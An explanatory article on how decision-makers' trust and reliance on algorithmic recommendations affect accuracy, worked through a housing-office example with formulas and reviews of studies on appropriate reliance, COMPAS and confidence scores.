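# Trust, Accuracy and Reliance on Algorithmic Recommendations in High-Stakes Decisions

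## Predictions, recommendations and the people who decide

Judges, housing officers, social workers and doctors increasingly make decisions with a statistical model's output in front of them. The model might estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or a patient is to get worse overnight. The software often also recommends an action, such as releasing the defendant or admitting the patient, but a person usually makes the final decision. Whether the software improves that decision depends on how often its advice is right and on what the person does with it. People sometimes follow advice they doubt or ignore advice they believe. Much of the vocabulary for describing how people use such advice comes from older research on autopilots, ships and factory controls.

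### One hundred applications for housing

Suppose an official in a city housing office has to decide 100 applications for emergency housing. The city must give a room to any household that would otherwise have nowhere to sleep within the month. She judges which households qualify using a form, some letters and perhaps a phone call. Working alone, she gets 70 of the 100 right. The office then buys a system that uses the same files to produce advice on each application, and the advice is right in 80 cases.

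A *prediction* is the system's estimate of an unknown fact about a case, such as a 65% chance that a household will have nowhere to sleep. A *recommendation* is the action the system proposes after applying a rule or cutoff to the prediction. With a cutoff of 50%, the system recommends giving this household a room. If a manager who is short of rooms raises the cutoff to 70%, the system recommends refusing, although the prediction is still 65%. An official can therefore reject a recommendation while accepting the prediction behind it.

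*Accuracy*, written *a*, is the share of cases in which the system's advice is right, here 0.8. The same share for the official working alone is *h*, here 0.7. Both measures count a family wrongly turned away and a room wrongly given as one error each, which is a real simplification. Calculating them also requires knowing the right answer in each case. The example assumes these answers are known, but in a working housing office nobody learns whether a household that got a room would have slept outside without it.

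Each decision is a yes or a no, so there are four possibilities for each file. If the official's and the system's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, we can find the counts by multiplication. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.7 of the files, or 56, and the other three counts are calculated the same way.

| | Official right | Official wrong | Total |
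|---|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| **System wrong** | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The official and the system agree in 62 files, both right in 56 and both wrong in 6, so the advice changes nothing there. The result depends on how she handles the other 38. If she follows the advice in all of them, she makes 80 right decisions in total, and if she ignores it in all of them, she stays at 70. If she followed it only when it was right, she would reach 94, and if she followed it only when it was wrong, she would fall to 56. A short formula links her reliance on the advice to her accuracy.

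Assuming that the official's and the system's errors are independent is convenient but probably wrong, because both work from the same letters and a forged eviction notice may mislead both. If the official is still right in 70 of 100 files and the system in 80, and their errors overlap as much as possible, both are right in 70 files, only the system is right in 10, and both are wrong in 20. The official is never right when the system is wrong, so her judgment adds nothing to the advice. If the errors overlap as little as possible, both are right in 50 files, only the system is right in 30, and only the official is right in 20, so at least one of them is right in every file. The two accuracies are the same in both scenarios, so they are not enough to determine how useful the pairing could be.

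### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

*Reliance*, written *r*, is a measure of behaviour, defined as the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker adopts the system's advice. If the official switches to the advice in 19 of the 38 disputed files, *r* is 0.5. The other 19 are *overrides*, final decisions that depart from the system's recommendation. Anyone with the case records can count the switches and overrides, provided the office recorded the official's own view before showing her the advice.

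Trust is harder to define. Most later work starts from *Trust in Automation*, a review by two engineers, Lee and See (2004). It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable to it. The agent can be a machine or a person. Earlier authors had used the word "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and even actions. Lee and See separated these using a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances permit. For example, the housing official checks some old files and comes to believe that the system is usually right. Her attitude changes as she grows comfortable relying on it, and she forms an intention to follow it the next time its advice differs from her own judgement.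 Her behaviour is what she actually does when that happens. Lee and See put trust at the attitude stage and reliance at the behaviour stage, and conclude that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

Trust can also be defined more narrowly as the decision-maker's belief about how accurate the system is, written *t*. One of the older definitions that Lee and See collect similarly describes trust as an expectation tied to subjective probability. This definition makes it possible to compare *t* directly with the system's actual accuracy, *a*, because both are in the same units. An official who thinks the system is right 60% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time, underestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

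*t* leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by trust. Lee and See say that people base trust in automation on its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which it was built. Only performance enters *t* directly. The housing official might accept that the advice is right in 80 files out of 100 and still feel uneasy about it, because she suspects that the city bought the system to save money on rooms. Her answer to a questionnaire item such as "Do you trust the system?" will mix her accurate belief about the advice with her negative attitude toward it.

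Neither kind of trust is the same as reliance, and two cases show how far apart they can drift.

The law can bar officials from relying on a system they trust. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores offenders on their risk of committing another crime. The court let judges consider the scores for some purposes, such as deciding whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community. Judges may not use them to decide whether to incarcerate an offender or how severe the sentence should be, the Wisconsin Law Journal (2016) reported. For those decisions, a judge who thinks COMPAS is excellent may have high trust (*t*), but her reliance (*r*) should be zero. It may not be zero in practice. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin expected a high score to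 make the minimum sentence much less likely anyway. If he is right, judges still rely on the scores to some extent in sentencing, but that reliance goes unrecorded.

In a hypothetical reverse case, the housing official guesses that the system is right in only 60 files of 100, which is worse than she does alone. But her manager demands a written justification for every override, and each one takes her 20 minutes. Overriding the system in all 38 disputed files would mean nearly 13 hours of writing, so she overrides it in the four that trouble her most and follows its advice in the other 34. Her reliance is about 0.89, and from the records she appears to trust the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may not trust a system highly and may still have to rely on it. Lee and See mention the opposite case, in which operators trust the automation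 but leave it off because engaging it is more trouble than it is worth.

In both cases a rule limits the official's freedom to act on her own opinion. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites a proposal by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir that trust and reliance should be less closely related when people have less freedom to decide. Officials in public administration often have limited freedom of this kind. Trust and reliance can also diverge for reasons other than rules. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, apparently because approaching an expert was socially harder.

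Patton collected studies that had measured both people's reported trust and their behaviour. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual results ran from −0.23 to 0.71, but the spread is partly noise, since the 0.71 comes from a study of six people. These correlations compare different people, so they don't show whether one person relies more on a system as her own trust in it grows. Something like that does seem to happen. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, and found that greater reliability raised both trust and use, but raised trust ratings twice as fast.

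The evidence is mixed on whether the gap between reported trust and behaviour would close if researchers replaced vague questions with ones about accuracy alone. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between the two. It also cites a study by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability, which are trust in the narrow sense of *t*, did not match their use of it. A survey of what officials think of a system is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they do.

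### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and the usual names for these errors come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the automation properly or can bias their decisions (automation bias is the best-known form). *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, and Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and drifted off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

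In the housing table, misuse causes errors among the 14 files where only the official was right, and disuse causes them among the 24 where only the system was. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term *abuse* for designers and managers automating a task without due regard for how it will affect people's performance, and they observe that abuse can produce both misuse and disuse. A manager who makes every override take 20 minutes, without asking which overrides were good ones, may be an example.

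Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the system's actual accuracy (*t* = *a*). An official who puts the housing system's accuracy at 80% is calibrated. At 95% she would be overtrusting it, and at 60% she would show what Lee and See call distrust. They expect overtrust to lead to misuse and distrust to disuse. This is sensible as a tendency, but the official who dreads the paperwork underestimates the system's accuracy by 20 points and still follows it almost every time. Correcting her estimate would barely change her decisions, while removing the paperwork might change them a great deal.

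### Average accuracy and the case at hand

An accuracy of 80% is an average over many cases. An official decides one case at a time, and the chance that the advice is right for that particular case may be quite different.

Suppose 60 of the applications come from families and 40 from single adults. The system is right in 54 of the family files (90%) and 26 of the others (65%), so the total is still 80. An official who trusts the system at 80% for every application is perfectly calibrated on average, but she undertrusts it by 10 points when a family applies and overtrusts it by 15 when a single adult does. In Lee and See's terms, trust has high *specificity* when it follows the capability of a particular part of the system, or its capability at a particular moment, and high *resolution* when large differences in capability produce correspondingly large differences in trust. If an official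 notices that the system does worse with single adults but lowers her trust for them only from 82% to 78%, her trust has some specificity but very little resolution.

The system's advice is less likely to be right when the official disagrees with it. Of the 62 files in the table where they agree, both are right in 56, or about 90%. Of the 38 where they disagree, the system is right in 24, or about 63%. The quoted accuracy of 80% therefore overstates the advice's accuracy in the files where she has to choose between it and her own view. Following the advice is still the better choice in those files, because her own accuracy falls even further, to 14 of the 38, or about 37%.

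Individual risk scores used in court are also based on group averages. According to the *Loomis* opinion as published by FindLaw, COMPAS compares information about an offender with data on a similar group and does not predict that individual's specific likelihood of reoffending. Eric Loomis scored as high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The scores grouped him with people who had often reoffended, without accounting for how he differed from them. Any statistical prediction has this limit. Using narrower groups can reduce the problem, but the prediction still depends on a group.

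For advice from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, there may not even be a reliable figure for average accuracy, because many of the questions people ask them have no answer key. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, argue that earlier research mostly explains how people come to trust a system and rarely addresses whether a specific recommendation is worth relying on. They test the recommendation itself by asking the model the same question repeatedly, then reordering the options or rewording the question without changing the decision, then adding plausible details, and then widening the context. They record the stage at which the recommendation flips. Recommendations that survived more of these tests also drew more agreement from independent human judges in all seven models, and the effect was statistically significant in six. Human agreement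 doesn't establish that a recommendation is correct, and a model can give the same wrong answer in every test. Still, there would be no good reason to rely on a housing recommendation that reversed when someone listed "refuse" before "grant", whatever the system's record.

### Who bears the errors

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, call a decision high-stakes when a mistake may cause material, financial or health-related harm. Loss of liberty belongs on that list too. If the housing office wrongly refuses a family, they can end up on the street, and if it gives a room to the wrong family, another that needed it can go without. A benefit payment stopped in error can mean missed rent, and a patient whom a hospital wrongly ranks as low priority may get care too late. In several of the six studies that Fike and colleagues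 reviewed, participants were told about a risk but had nothing material at stake, so applying laboratory findings to settings like these requires some caution.

Under Lee and See's definition, a person who trusts is vulnerable to the outcome. That was true on the ships and in the cockpits where the research began. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, were aboard when it ran aground. The housing official isn't in that position. If she follows bad advice or overrides good advice, the loss falls on the applicant, who had no part in deciding how far to trust the system.

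## What reliance is and how it is measured

Reliance is hard to measure because a decision can match the advice without being influenced by it. The housing official might have given the same family a room without opening the software. Researchers use different measures to deal with this problem, and the same official can seem cautious on one and too trusting on another.

### Agreement and switching

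The easiest measure to collect is the *agreement fraction*, the share of all final decisions that match the system's advice. A city could calculate it from ordinary case records. But the official and the system already agree in 62 of the 100 housing files before she sees any advice, so she would score 62% even if she ignored the software. If she adopted the advice in half of the 38 disputed files, she would score 81%. Skill also raises the figure, since an official who got 90 files right alone, with errors independent of the system's, would match it in 74 files even if the advice had no influence on her.

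The *switch fraction* uses only the files where the person and the system disagree at first, and it equals *r*. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also define reliance this way in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, arguing that reliance has no clear meaning when the two recommend the same thing.

Counting switches requires a *sequential* design, in which the person answers before seeing the advice and can then revise the answer. In a *concurrent* design, the person sees the case and the advice together and answers once. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design and four a concurrent one (some ran both). Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer the concurrent design because many real decisions have no separate step in which the person answers alone, and because people may cling to their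 first answer.

It isn't clear how much it matters whether people answer before or after seeing the recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues asked online participants to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw an algorithm's recommendation with the question, and others saw it only after answering. Guo and colleagues, who reanalysed the experiment, report that the original study found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or error rates. This result offers some reassurance about the sequential design, but it comes from a single experiment.

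Both measures also miss reliance that doesn't change a person's answer. Suppose the official is unsure about an application, leans towards refusing, sees that the system also recommends refusing, and stops checking. The advice has affected her work, but she hasn't switched. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave such cases out of their measures because, when all the answers match, nobody can tell objectively whether the person relied on the system or on herself.

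### Estimates on a scale

An official who gives a probability instead of a yes or a no can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Say she puts a household's chance of having nowhere to sleep at 40%, the system predicts 65%, and she settles on 55%. She has moved 15 of the 25 points, so the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the prediction and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis has this fraction upside down, which would give 1.67 for the same shift.)

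The measure is unreliable when the two initial estimates are close together. If her estimate is 64%, the system's is 65%, and she drops to 62% after rereading a letter, her weight of advice is 2, even though she moved away from the advice. If the two initial estimates are equal, the weight is undefined. A group's mean weight is also ambiguous, since 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it.

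The weight also doesn't show whether the decision changed. With a cutoff of 50%, moving from 40% to 55% changes the decision from refusing a room to granting one, while moving from 40% to 48% leaves it the same. Moving from 55% to a recommended 65% has a weight of 1 but doesn't change the decision either. People also don't apply cutoffs consistently. In Fogliato's experiment, participants' probabilities of rearrest did not correspond consistently to their yes-or-no predictions, and Guo and colleagues found in their reanalysis that participants did better when giving probabilities.

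One advantage of numerical estimates is that errors can cancel. If the official expects 40 households to need rooms next month, the system predicts 60, and the true number is 50, averaging the two gives the right answer. Yes-or-no decisions lack this advantage because there is no halfway point between giving a family a room and refusing it.

### What reliance does to accuracy

Suppose the official follows the advice in a share *r* of the disputed files, and has no discernment, so she follows it just as often when it is wrong as when it is right. She still gets the 56 files where both parties are right. Of the 24 files where only the system is right, she gets 24*r*. Of the 14 where only she is right, she keeps 14(1 − *r*). Her total is

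56 + 24*r* + 14(1 − *r*) = 70 + 10*r*

so with *r* = 0.5 she gets 75 files right. The general version works the same way. Let *b* be the share of cases in which both are right. Then only the system is right in *a* − *b* of the cases, only the person is right in *h* − *b*, and

final accuracy = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*r* + (*h* − *b*)(1 − *r*) = *h* + (*a* − *h*)*r*

The *b* cancels, so the result doesn't depend on how much the two parties' errors overlap. Switching in half of the disputed files takes her from 70 to 75, whether there are 10 such files (the most overlap possible) or 50 (the least).

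This formula is a weighted average of *h* and *a*, so its result always lies between them. An official without discernment therefore cannot outperform the better of the two parties, whatever share of the advice she follows. She can get above the system's 80, towards a perfect chooser's 94, only by telling right advice from wrong.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. The formula predicts this result when people follow some of the advice and reject the rest but can't tell good advice from bad. The average mixes many different tasks, so it can't establish that poor discernment is the cause unless discernment is also measured.

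### Telling right advice from wrong

Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriate reliance with two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. In the housing office, the first rate is calculated from the 24 files where only the system was right, and the second from the 14 where only the official was right.

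The table shows three officials who each follow the advice in 19 of the 38 disputed files. They differ only in which 19.

| Advice followed in disputed files | Agreement | *r* | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers kept | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 right, 7 wrong | 81% | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 19 right, 0 wrong | 81% | 0.5 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 5 right, 14 wrong | 81% | 0.5 | 21% | 0% | 61% |

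Agreement and switching are identical in all three rows, while accuracy varies by 28 points. The paired rates do distinguish the officials, provided they are read together. Someone who ignores all advice keeps every right first answer and corrects none of the wrong ones, while someone who follows all of it does the opposite. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who follows right and wrong advice equally often, and any excess over 100% is how much more often the person follows right advice than wrong.

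Schemmer and colleagues tried out their measures in an experiment where participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They analysed the answers of 199 people. Each judged 16 reviews, answering once alone and once after seeing the system's advice, and earned 12 cents for every correct decision. The system was 86% accurate on reviews in general, but the researchers chose test reviews on which it was right only half the time so that they would have enough wrong advice to study.

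In the group that saw the advice without any explanation, participants corrected 29.6% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right, and kept 71.9% of their right ones when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But it also means that participants followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time, which is almost exactly how often they followed right advice. A person who rejected about seven in ten disputed recommendations at random would have scored about the same. The accuracy figures fit this reading. Participants were right 55.5% of the time alone, and with *a* at 50% and *r* at about 0.29, the formula for someone without discernment predicts 53.9% after advice. Their actual accuracy was 53.94%. A match that close is partly luck, but it leaves little room for discernment. (The group that also saw which words had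 driven the advice did somewhat better, with a gap of about eight points between the rates at which it followed right and wrong advice.)

Even a skilled official won't score 100% on both rates, because some of the system's errors are random. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish these from systematic errors, which a person can learn to spot. If the system keeps misreading letters from one landlord, the official can start checking those letters herself, but random errors have no pattern she could use to decide which files to check.

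### When nobody records a first answer

Most offices don't ask officials for an opinion before showing them the advice, so they can't calculate the paired rates. Schoeffer and colleagues work with what is left, which is the advice, the final decision and the right answer. A final decision is right if the person either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, so

final accuracy = *a* × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong advice overridden)

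Overriding a wrong recommendation guarantees a correct decision only when there are two options. If a wrong "refuse" is overridden, the only other choice is "grant", but a doctor choosing among five diagnoses can reject a wrong one and pick another wrong one.

The official with *r* = 0.5 and no discernment makes a final decision that matches the system's in 68 of the 80 files where it is right, or 85%. She overrides it in seven of the 20 files where it is wrong, or 35%. Her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35, which is 75% again. The 85% is higher than the 50% she gets on the first of the paired rates because "following" in this formula includes simple agreement, and she would have decided 56 of those 68 files correctly anyway.

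The same bookkeeping gives a simple test of whether a person adds anything to the system. The system's own accuracy is made up of the right advice the person followed and the right advice she overrode. Subtracting it from the final accuracy leaves

final accuracy − *a* = right overrides − wrong overrides

with both kinds of override counted as shares of all cases. The official made 19 overrides, of which seven were right and 12 wrong, so she ended five files below the system's 80. A person improves on the system only if more than half of her overrides are right.

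Very different behaviour can produce the same accuracy. Another official might follow 90% of the right advice and override only 15% of the wrong advice. She would also reach 75% accuracy, but with 11 overrides instead of 19. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore argue against judging a change, such as new training or a redesigned screen, by accuracy alone, because two changes can look equally effective when one makes people override more and the other makes them override less. Counting overrides alone is no better, since the count doesn't show how many were right.

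### Following too much, or following in the wrong cases

Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Guo and colleagues argue that this definition leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed the advice too rarely. Yet researchers find that the losses came mostly from cases in which people accepted wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. The definition does not separate how often people follow the advice from how well they choose when to follow it.

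To separate these, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the system's answer, and chooses between the two answers. They then compare four scores. In the housing office, with *r* = 0.5 and no discernment, these would be:

- 80, the *baseline*, from always following the better party;
- 94, the *benchmark*, from the rational decision-maker choosing freely;
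- 89, from the rational decision-maker when she has to follow the advice in exactly 19 disputed files, as the official did;
- 75, the official's actual score.

The drop from 94 to 89 is the *reliance loss*, caused by following the advice at the wrong rate. The drop from 89 to 75 is the *discrimination loss*, caused by following it in the wrong files. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance between the baseline and the benchmark, here 14 points, to compare experiments with different tasks. The official's reliance loss is then about 0.36 and her discrimination loss is 1.

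A perfect chooser would follow the advice in 24 of the 38 disputed files. If the official also followed it in 24 files but still picked them at random, her reliance loss would be zero, and by Guo and colleagues' definition she would no longer be under-relying. But she would still follow wrong advice in about nine files and reject right advice in about nine others, so her accuracy would rise only from 75% to about 76%.

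The benchmark of 94 is generous, because it assumes that the rational decision-maker can always work out who is right, and a real file may not contain the evidence. The benchmarks in the published analyses are also too high when every case is different, as with written reviews or exam questions, because they treat the observed outcomes as known. Guo and colleagues also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and report that it supported the same conclusions.

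They applied the method to Fogliato's experiment and two others. In one of these, Bansal and colleagues gave participants questions from the American law school admission test and an AI adviser that was about as accurate as they were. Participants did better with the advice than they or the AI did alone. They also followed the advice more often than was optimal, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations of the advice hadn't helped because participants over-relied on it. In the reanalysis, however, the reliance loss was tiny, and nearly all of the shortfall came from accepting advice on the wrong questions.

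The other experiment, by Lai and Tan, also used hotel reviews, but with an AI that was consistently better than the participants. Even the rational decision-maker gained very little from seeing the human answers. So participants failed to beat the AI mostly because of how the researchers had set up the task, rather than because of poor judgment.

### Competing definitions and a test with experts

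Researchers have not settled on one definition of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results, kept the 22 studies that measured it with people's actual decisions, and sorted them into three views. Ten studies take the *traditional* view and compare the advice with the final decision. Ten take the *appropriateness* view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two take the *dominance* view of Cabitza and colleagues and assess whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

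The three views give different results for the six housing files where both parties are wrong. If the official never looks at the advice, the traditional view still counts these files as over-reliance, because her final decision matches wrong advice. The appropriateness view excludes them because there was no disagreement to resolve, and the dominance view counts them as "detrimental reliance". It seems odd to say that someone relied on advice she never read, and only the appropriateness view avoids this.

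The over-reliance rate also depends on the denominator. The official with *r* = 0.5 and no discernment gives up seven right answers for wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues would divide by the 14 files in which the official was initially right and the advice was wrong, which gives 50%. The definition that Raees and Papangelis give in their appendix divides by all 38 disagreements, which gives 18%. A reader who compared two published over-reliance rates without checking the formulas could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

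A bigger problem with applying these studies to courts and welfare offices is who took part. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, on tasks such as classifying birds, finishing mazes or spotting fake reviews. In seven studies the researchers simulated the AI. Novices have little knowledge to help them catch a system's mistakes, so their discernment may be a poor guide to a judge's or a nurse's.

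*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) tested people who did know their subject, 23 experienced trivia players, in 24 team matches with AI teammates drawn from a pool of 16. In the part of the game that measured advice-taking, each team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly picked AI answer was right 59.4% of the time. The players clearly had discernment, because their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have achieved by always choosing the better of the two AI answers.

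Gor and colleagues report more under-reliance than over-reliance. Teams failed to take up a right AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where their own was wrong, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they could have. But in many of the cases behind the second figure, at least one AI agreed with the team's right answer, so the team was under little pressure to change it. When neither AI agreed with the team's first answer, over-reliance was more common than under-reliance, at 12.9% against 2.0%. The 12.9% is only eight cases out of 62. The published group sizes also add up to more than the study's 1,440 decisions, so none of these rates is very firm.

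Much of the under-reliance came from having two AI advisers. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, teams missed the right answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). Those 20 cases were about half of all the missed opportunities in the study, and they couldn't arise in an office with a single system.

The teams' low error rates probably also make them look better than they were. In about half of the cases they had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it, so they had little to give up by switching. Trivia answers are also often easy to recognise. A player who can't think of the element midway between boron and fluorine will probably know that "nitrogen" is right on seeing it, whereas a housing official can't tell whether "grant" is the right decision just by reading it.

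## How much reliance a system's accuracy justifies

When the housing official and the system disagree about an application, she can't look up which of them is right. She can only compare how often the system's advice is right in similar cases with how sure she is of her own answer. This comparison gives a benchmark for how much of the advice she should follow.

### When to follow contrary advice

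Write *c* for the official's confidence, the chance that her own answer is right in the case at hand. Assume that she judges this chance well, so that she really is right in 80% of the files where she feels 80% sure. Assume also that her evidence is independent of the system's. They can then disagree in two ways. Either the system is right and she is wrong, which has probability *a*(1 − *c*), or she is right and the system is wrong, which has probability *c*(1 − *a*). So

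chance that contrary advice is right = *a*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *a*)]

This is above one half exactly when *a* is greater than *c*. She should therefore follow contrary advice when its accuracy exceeds her own confidence, and otherwise keep her answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) uses the same rule. With more than two options, she and the system may both be wrong, which lowers the chance that the advice is right, but the same rule applies.

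If the official is 70% sure of every answer and the system is 80% accurate, she should follow it in all 38 disputed files. But people are usually surer of some answers than others. Suppose she is right 90% of the time in 50 straightforward files and guesses in the other 50, so that she is still right in 70 overall. She and the system will disagree in about 13 of the straightforward files and 25 of the others. Under the rule, she keeps her answer in the 13 and follows the advice in the 25, and so gets 85 files right, compared with the system's 80. Her reliance is 25 out of 38, or about 0.66. The same pair of accuracies, 0.7 and 0.8, can therefore justify complete or only partial reliance, depending on how well she knows which of her answers are likely to be wrong.

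The rule can also go wrong if she misjudges the system's accuracy. Suppose she is 80% confident that a household doesn't qualify, and the system recommends giving it a room. The system is right 70% of the time, but she believes it is right 90% of the time. She calculates a 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, chance that the advice is right, so she follows it. The actual chance is 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.24), or 37%. Although she has applied the rule correctly, over 100 disagreements like this one she would make about 26 more mistakes by following the advice than by ignoring it.

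The same overestimate would have done no harm if she had been only 60% confident, because she should then have switched anyway. Miscalibrated trust changes her decision only when her confidence lies between the system's real accuracy and the accuracy she believes it has. The harm also depends on the size of the gap between her confidence and the real accuracy. If the system is right 72% of the time and she is 73% confident, it hardly matters whose answer she uses. As Guo and colleagues point out, counting every wrongly accepted recommendation as one unit of over-reliance ignores the size of this gap.

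### Knowing which advice is good

The system's accuracy can also vary from file to file. In the earlier example, it was right in 90% of the 60 applications from families and 65% of the 40 from single adults. An official who is 70% confident in her own judgment on every application should follow the system for families and decide for herself for single adults. She would get 82 of the 100 applications right, two more than if she always followed the system.

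Many systems report a confidence score with each answer, which could let a person adjust their reliance case by case. Li and Steyvers distinguish two properties of such scores. They are calibrated if answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. They have *metacognitive sensitivity* if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. A system that is right 66% of the time and gives every answer a score of 66% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to follow.

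Li and Steyvers tested how much this matters with 110 people, each working with one of five AIs. In each of 100 trials, participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and picked the most common of four colours. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence score, could revise their own answer, and learned the right one. The sensitivity figure below is the chance that an AI's right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one, so 0.5 means the scores did not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

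| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was no better at the task than the participants, but they did as well with it as with the best of the other AIs. An office that chose between systems only on average accuracy would have rejected it. However, a sensitivity of 0.99 is close to perfect, and people who are told the correct answer after every trial can learn what the scores mean much faster than a housing official could.

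Confidence scores can also mislead. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes it as rational for a person who disagrees with an AI to adopt the answer of whichever is more confident, but finds that this doesn't always make decisions more accurate. In one of its experiments, correcting people's self-confidence reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, and increased them when its confidence didn't match its correctness. Calibration can't remove these mismatches, because even a well-calibrated system is wrong in one of every ten cases it scores at 90%, and a well-calibrated person is most likely to defer to it when its score is that high.

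Considering advice also takes time. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a paper from the late 1980s, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) imagine a user who is right 60% of the time alone and an aid that is right 70% of the time. The user can't tell good recommendations from bad and accepts half of them. Considering them leaves her so little time for the other decisions that she gets only 40% of those right. Her overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 55%, which is lower than her accuracy alone or the aid's. Without the lost time, it would have been 65%. Lehner and colleagues conclude that a user who can't tell good advice from bad should either routinely accept it or routinely ignore it. In another of their examples, the user can predict 70% of the time whether her own answer would be right, and she uses the aid only when she expects to be wrong. Her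 accuracy rises to 74%, assuming that the prediction takes no time.

People seem to follow advice less than this benchmark justifies. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People adopted the right advice 34% of the time and kept their own right answers 80% of the time. Their reliance was therefore about 0.29, and they ended up right in 17 or 18 of every 34 disputed cases. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 21. These figures are averages over all ten datasets, so always following the AI may not have been the best policy in each.

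### How far to move an estimate

When the advice is a number, the official has to decide how much weight to give it. In the earlier example, she forecast that 40 households would need rooms next month, and the system forecast 60. If she gives the system's forecast a weight of *w*, her final forecast is (1 − *w*) × 40 + *w* × 60. The best *w* depends on how large her errors and the system's errors usually are, and on whether they tend to be in the same direction.

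Let σₕ and σₐ be the standard deviations of her errors and the system's, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Assume that neither party is systematically too high or too low. The average squared error of the combined forecast is then

(1 − *w*)²σₕ² + *w*²σₐ² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσₕσₐ

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

*w* = (σₕ² − ρσₕσₐ) ÷ (σₕ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₕσₐ)

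Suppose her typical error is 20 households and the system's is 10. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the best weight on the system's forecast is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8, so she should forecast 56. The combined forecast has a typical error of about 8.9 households, slightly lower than the system's, even though her own forecast is much less accurate.

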